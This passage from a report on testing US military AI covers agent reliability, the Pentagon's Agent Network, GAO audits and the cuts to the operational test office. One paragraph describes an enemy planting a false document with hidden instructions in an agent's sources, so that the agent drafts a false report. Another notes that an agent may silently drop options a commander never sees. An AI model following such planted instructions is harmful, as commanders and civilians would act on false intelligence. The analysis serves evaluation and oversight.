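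Repeated runs of one task resemble each other, as images from one flight do. In the same experiment, the correlation between runs of a task was 0.78. If testers ran an agent with that correlation five times on each of 12 different searches, the 60 runs would give about as much information about its average success as 15 independent runs. Testers need many different searches to estimate the average, and repeated runs to find which searches give inconsistent results.

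Variation also makes updates harder to check. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis in which researchers had to run a set of 500 coding tasks about nine times to detect an improvement of two percentage points, and about 36 times to detect an improvement of one point. Detecting a decline of the same size would take a similar number of runs. With new models due within 30 days of release, a programme could easily miss a small decline.

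*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently an agent succeeds, and also whether it takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of computing and money each time. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) adds two tests that would suit a headquarters. One rewords the request without changing its meaning, and the other makes the agent's tools fail or return incomplete answers. For the missile search, testers might phrase one order in five ways and cut off the radar records halfway through.

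These experiments used benchmark tasks such as coding, so their percentages do not apply to military planning. But the experiments support Richard and colleagues' main concern about repeatability, which the review had only inferred.

### Agent Network

The Pentagon is already building agents for commanders. In June 2026, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced the project, which the CDAO runs with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The agents are meant to turn what they find in military systems into options for commanders "within seconds". The department says they do not select or strike targets on their own. The project builds on work by the software companies Palantir and Lumbra.

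The announcement promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but gives no measures, thresholds or schedule. The department does not appear to have published a test plan or results since. Tucker (2026) reported continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*.

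The scale could be large, as Harper reported in September in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026), which covers the existing Pentagon system that Palantir's command-and-control work underpins. When the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office in November, the department said existing programmes would continue without interruption (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Vincent reported that experts were urging the renamed office to publish more about its work, as the CDAO had done.

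Secrecy may explain some of the silence, but the department could publish its methods without the results. The methods are worth asking for because Agent Network's testers would not find instructions in either the AI manual or the guidebook on autonomous systems. The manual excludes generative AI, and the guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act.

The promise that commanders stay in charge also depends on assumptions about supervision, the only group of assumptions for which Richard and colleagues assessed no remedies. A commander who chooses among three options in a few seconds may never learn that the agent discarded a fourth, or which sources it skipped.

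### Can narrow claims still be supported?

A programme could respond by claiming less. For the agent that searches for missile batteries, it might claim only this:

> When an analyst names a sector, the agent searches three listed sources and drafts a report that cites an image or radar record for every sighting. A separate program blocks every other action. The agent starts each watch with the same memory.

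Each restriction restores an assumption that testers need. The list of sources fixes what the agent can connect to, and clearing its memory means the agent is the same on Friday as it was on Monday. Testers can check the blocking program in the ordinary way, by staging hundreds of forbidden actions. They can also check whether each citation supports the sighting it is cited for, which is far easier than judging whether a whole plan was wise.

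One objection is that this removes much of what makes an agent useful. A partial answer is to let the memory grow but keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was when certified. Richard and colleagues suggest running the frozen copy on a sample of live inputs. Suppose two fresh copies of the agent disagree on 10 of 100 searches because of ordinary variation, while the fielded agent and the frozen copy disagree on 25. The memory has probably changed the agent's behaviour, and someone should find out whether the change is for the better.

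An enemy can also attack from inside the boundary by placing a false document in one of the three listed sources. The document might contain hidden instructions that the agent follows. The blocking program would still stop the agent from contacting a missile unit, but not from drafting a false report that cites the document.

Several narrow claims together do not establish a broad one. An agent could use only permitted sources, cite every sighting and behave the same way on every run, yet miss half the batteries. Testers would need a separate trial with known batteries to find that out.

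The case for narrow claims is therefore strongest for actions that a simple program can recognise and block, and weaker for the quality of an agent's judgement. Agent Network's testers could probably produce good evidence that its agents cannot send a strike order. To learn whether commanders notice when the best option is missing, the testers would have to remove it in some exercises and count how often anyone asks for it.

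## Are individual systems being tested as the rules require?

There appears to be no public count of how many US military AI systems have gone through the required tests. Most of the public evidence concerns policies, contracts, staff and oversight, and it shows weaknesses in each.

### The Air Force in 2023

The National Academies committee that studied Air Force testing heard from the service's test leaders and concluded in 2023 that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for buying, developing, testing and maintaining AI. In the few examples the committee knew of, such as Project Maven, the Air Force had added AI to a larger system already in the field, outside the usual acquisition process. One speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this".

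The study covers one service and predates the AI manual, so it is a baseline rather than a description of current testing. Testers without a standard process may still have tested some systems well.

### Testing policies and AI purchases

In December 2025, GAO compared the Pentagon's testing policies for all weapons, not only AI, with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital twins (detailed virtual copies of a product) and collecting users' opinions throughout. The Pentagon's policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices. Its policies largely omitted them for the two routes that account for most weapons spending, major programmes and the "middle tier" (a faster route for prototypes and quick fielding). GAO found the same gaps in documents from selected programmes.

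GAO assessed what the policies require, not how well anyone ran a test, and it left out optional guidance such as the 2025 guidebooks.

The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. It had not addressed any of them by 12 August 2026, according to a letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

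GAO's April 2026 review of 13 federal AI purchases included four by the Pentagon, which GAO chose from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. GAO grouped the agencies' difficulties into six areas and confirmed that all five agencies it studied had them. The areas listed in k4i's *Federal Agencies Are Buying AI Fast* include data rights, defining requirements, and testing and continuous evaluation.

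Two purchasing practices could make testing harder. Companies sometimes offered AI to agencies that had not written a requirement for it, which leaves testers without a threshold to test against. Agencies also bought AI as a service, where the company supplies the outputs, so testers might never get the model.

Pentagon officials told GAO that department policy did not require anyone to collect lessons from AI purchases, and the Pentagon agreed to change the policy. GAO examined contracts from September 2018 to February 2025. Nearly all of that period came before the AI manual, so the contracts provide little evidence of whether programmes now follow it.

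### The cuts to the operational test office

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the office that oversees operational and live-fire testing, to cut its civilian staff and drop any work that the law did not require. In his memorandum, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), he called some of the office's functions "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory" and said they hindered fielding weapons quickly. He expected to save $300 million a year. The memorandum also ended all contractor support within seven days and appointed Carroll Quade as acting director, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

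The office later regained some posts, as data from GAO show.

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Whole office, including other posts | 126 | 30 | 45 |

Only 106 of the original 126 posts were filled, so the loss of people was smaller than the loss of posts.

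In June 2026, GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff who assess programmes told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, programmes outside their expertise, or both. One gap was in electronic warfare, which would matter for the drone because someone has to judge whether its jamming tests are realistic. The end of a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

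The office's oversight list shrank by 92 programmes in a year, but not all of them still needed oversight. Some had finished testing, merged or ceased to exist. The office removed others because it decided that it no longer needed to oversee them.

The list covers a smaller share of middle-tier programmes. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, even though the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. The law does not explicitly give the office oversight of these programmes, and the office's staff fear that the armed services could use this faster route to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

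If the drone were one of the other 95 or so programmes, the AI manual would still apply to it, but no independent Pentagon office would have to approve its test strategy.

The figures on posts and programmes are strong evidence that the office can check less than before. The evidence of harm is weaker, because GAO reported a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, but no case of it happening. That warning relies on interviews with the remaining staff, who know the work best but have an interest in a larger office.

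Congress has pushed back. Warren and Norcross called the cuts "costly and reckless" and asked Hegseth to reverse them. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. Congress also wanted a report on the effects of the reorganisation within 60 days of passing the year's budget, but the Pentagon had not delivered it by May 2026. The department has since proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal year 2027, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*

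### The annual reports

The office's main public product is an annual report to Congress. The latest, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), came out in March. Quade writes in the introduction that the Pentagon needs significant and sustained investment in test facilities, partly to imitate enemy systems that use AI. Quade also wants testers to gather data on operators' workload, fatigue and frustration as AI use grows.

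The report is a poor source on how well a particular AI system works. It has chapters for each service's programmes but none for AI. It also has separate entries for ten programmes that serve the whole department, including the F-35 fighter, but Maven is not among them. Some other entries cover uncrewed aircraft, such as the Navy's MQ-25 Stingray, though these may not contain a learned model. Agent Network started too late to be included.

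On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of these reports from its public website. The Pentagon told Responsible Statecraft that adversaries could use AI to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into detailed profiles of US weaknesses. It said it had moved the reports to a secure site for authorised staff.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, argues that the removal appears to break federal law. One statute requires an unclassified version of the annual report, and another requires the Pentagon to post its reports to Congress on a public website. POGO found that on 17 August the files were still on the same website, available to anyone who knew their addresses, and it has published its own archive of them.

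The Pentagon's security argument has some merit, since software can now combine scattered facts faster than a team of analysts. It is much weaker for old reports, because foreign intelligence services have had up to 25 years to download them. Removing the links mainly inconveniences journalists, voters and congressional staff. The argument would be more relevant to future reports, but the official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not clarify whether the public could read them.

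Breaking Defense (2022) reported that the office had also left data on more than 20 programmes out of the public version of its 2021 report.

### What ten AI projects reported

GAO's October 2026 review of responsible AI comes closer to examining individual systems. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the results.

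| Subject | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Governance | All had taken at least one step |
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set one up in their guidance or begun to |
| Monitoring the system's outputs after deployment | 7 expected it to be continuous, and 3 did not know |
| Operational risks | 6 had identified some, and 4 had not |
| Requirements that matched the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets | 4 said the project had none |

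The organisations had done more to set up oversight than to define what their systems must do. An oversight body can meet regularly even if no one has written down performance requirements, such as how many launchers a recogniser must find.

The organisations gave these answers themselves, in a survey that ended in August 2025, so the answers do not show how well anyone tested the ten systems. GAO also warns that the results may not apply to the rest of the department. Even if GAO had picked the projects at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

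Some respondents in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) described obstacles that would also affect testing. The Marine Corps respondent said that responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force respondent said that companies' proprietary models did not reveal enough about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

The office meant to help such projects is understaffed. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the CDAO had filled only three of the ten posts in its Responsible AI Division by February 2026. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The department's working group on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four organisations told GAO that collaboration could have helped solve problems they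 faced in those months. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still unfinished.

The Pentagon agreed to GAO's recommendations to give the working group a charter and to address the staff shortage, but both recommendations were still open in late October. Congress has also ordered a team from across the department to write mandatory requirements for assessing AI models, according to the advocacy group ARI's *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA*. How much those requirements help the drone's testers will depend on whether the team demands measured results or only more documents.

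### Speed and rigour

Hegseth argued for speed when he announced a new acquisition system in November 2025. The plan was to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", meaning that the Pentagon would accept more failed programmes so that troops got new equipment sooner. Under the accompanying memorandum, officials must modernise test facilities, reduce oversight of testing and streamline testing requirements.

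The January 2026 AI strategy applies the same thinking to AI. As GAO describes it, the strategy puts the department on a wartime footing and sets new timelines for developing AI. It calls for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military uses, and it directs the department to measure how new AI affects missions. Operational testers measure mission performance, so they could use that instruction to argue for a proper trial.

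There is good evidence that the Pentagon is slow to deliver new capabilities, but weaker evidence that testing causes the delay. In June 2025, GAO found that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, compared with 10 years for 82 programmes in 2019. Programmes often blame delays on problems found in tests, but GAO calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" because it tends to expose plans that were unrealistic from the start.

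CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) argues for rigorous testing, but many of its recommendations would also save time. It recommends that operators work with developers early, when mistakes are cheapest to fix, and that contracts require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI. It also calls for shared simulation tools, so that each programme does not have to build its own, and for measures that testers can use to assess systems against principles such as equitability. It argues that safety rules for tests could change too, since losing an uncrewed aircraft does not endanger a pilot.

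DOT&E also wants to combine contractor, developmental and operational tests to shorten the process, so the two camps agree on much of the method. They disagree mainly about how much independent checking should remain.

Supporters of independent checks point out that Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals such as the M16 rifle, which jammed in Vietnam. Congress added live-fire testing to the office's duties in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle (Defense News, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). These cases are good evidence that a service may field a weapon with known faults, but they are too old to show how often AI systems would fail.

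Whether to test a system before fielding it depends on how likely a serious fault is and how soon users would notice it. Suppose a unit flies past 30 launchers a month. It reports 50% of them without the recogniser, 70% with a good one and 40% with a faulty one, so a good recogniser adds six reported launchers a month and a faulty one loses three. If the recogniser is good, delaying its use for a two-month test that reliably catches the fault would leave 12 more launchers unreported. If it is faulty and nobody would otherwise notice for a year, the test would prevent the unit from missing 36. On these invented figures, the Army should skip the test only if the chance of a fault is below 25%.

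If the unit would notice the fault on its own after three months, the test saves only nine launchers, and skipping it makes sense if the chance of a fault is no higher than 57%. The calculation leaves out false reports that could kill civilians, and including them would strengthen the case for testing. Fast fielding is therefore easiest to defend when failures are obvious and do little harm.

Both sides also rely on predictions. Hegseth predicts that faster delivery will lower the risk to troops and that the cuts will save $300 million a year, but Warren and Norcross say that, as of May 2026, the department had published no analysis to justify the reorganisation. The critics predict that more faulty weapons will reach troops and that the services will use the middle tier to avoid tests. Nobody has yet published evidence that either set of predictions has come true.

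### What the public record cannot show

A system may have been tested even if no results are public. The services and contractors rarely publish results from developmental testing, and much operational testing of sensors, electronic warfare and intelligence tools is classified. GAO's auditors can see classified material but cannot always publish what they find. Responsible Statecraft reported that in July 2026 the Pentagon blocked the release of a GAO report on the F-35 because it considered some of the information too sensitive.

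The number of systems is uncertain. CDAO officials told GAO that there were probably more AI uses than the 378 reported by February 2026. Some of the reported uses may never need an operational test, so dividing the number of known tests by 378 would not give a meaningful testing rate.

The Pentagon could answer much of the question without revealing any weaknesses. It could publish how many AI-enabled systems need an operational test, how many have an approved test strategy, how many have completed the test and how many went into the field under a waiver.
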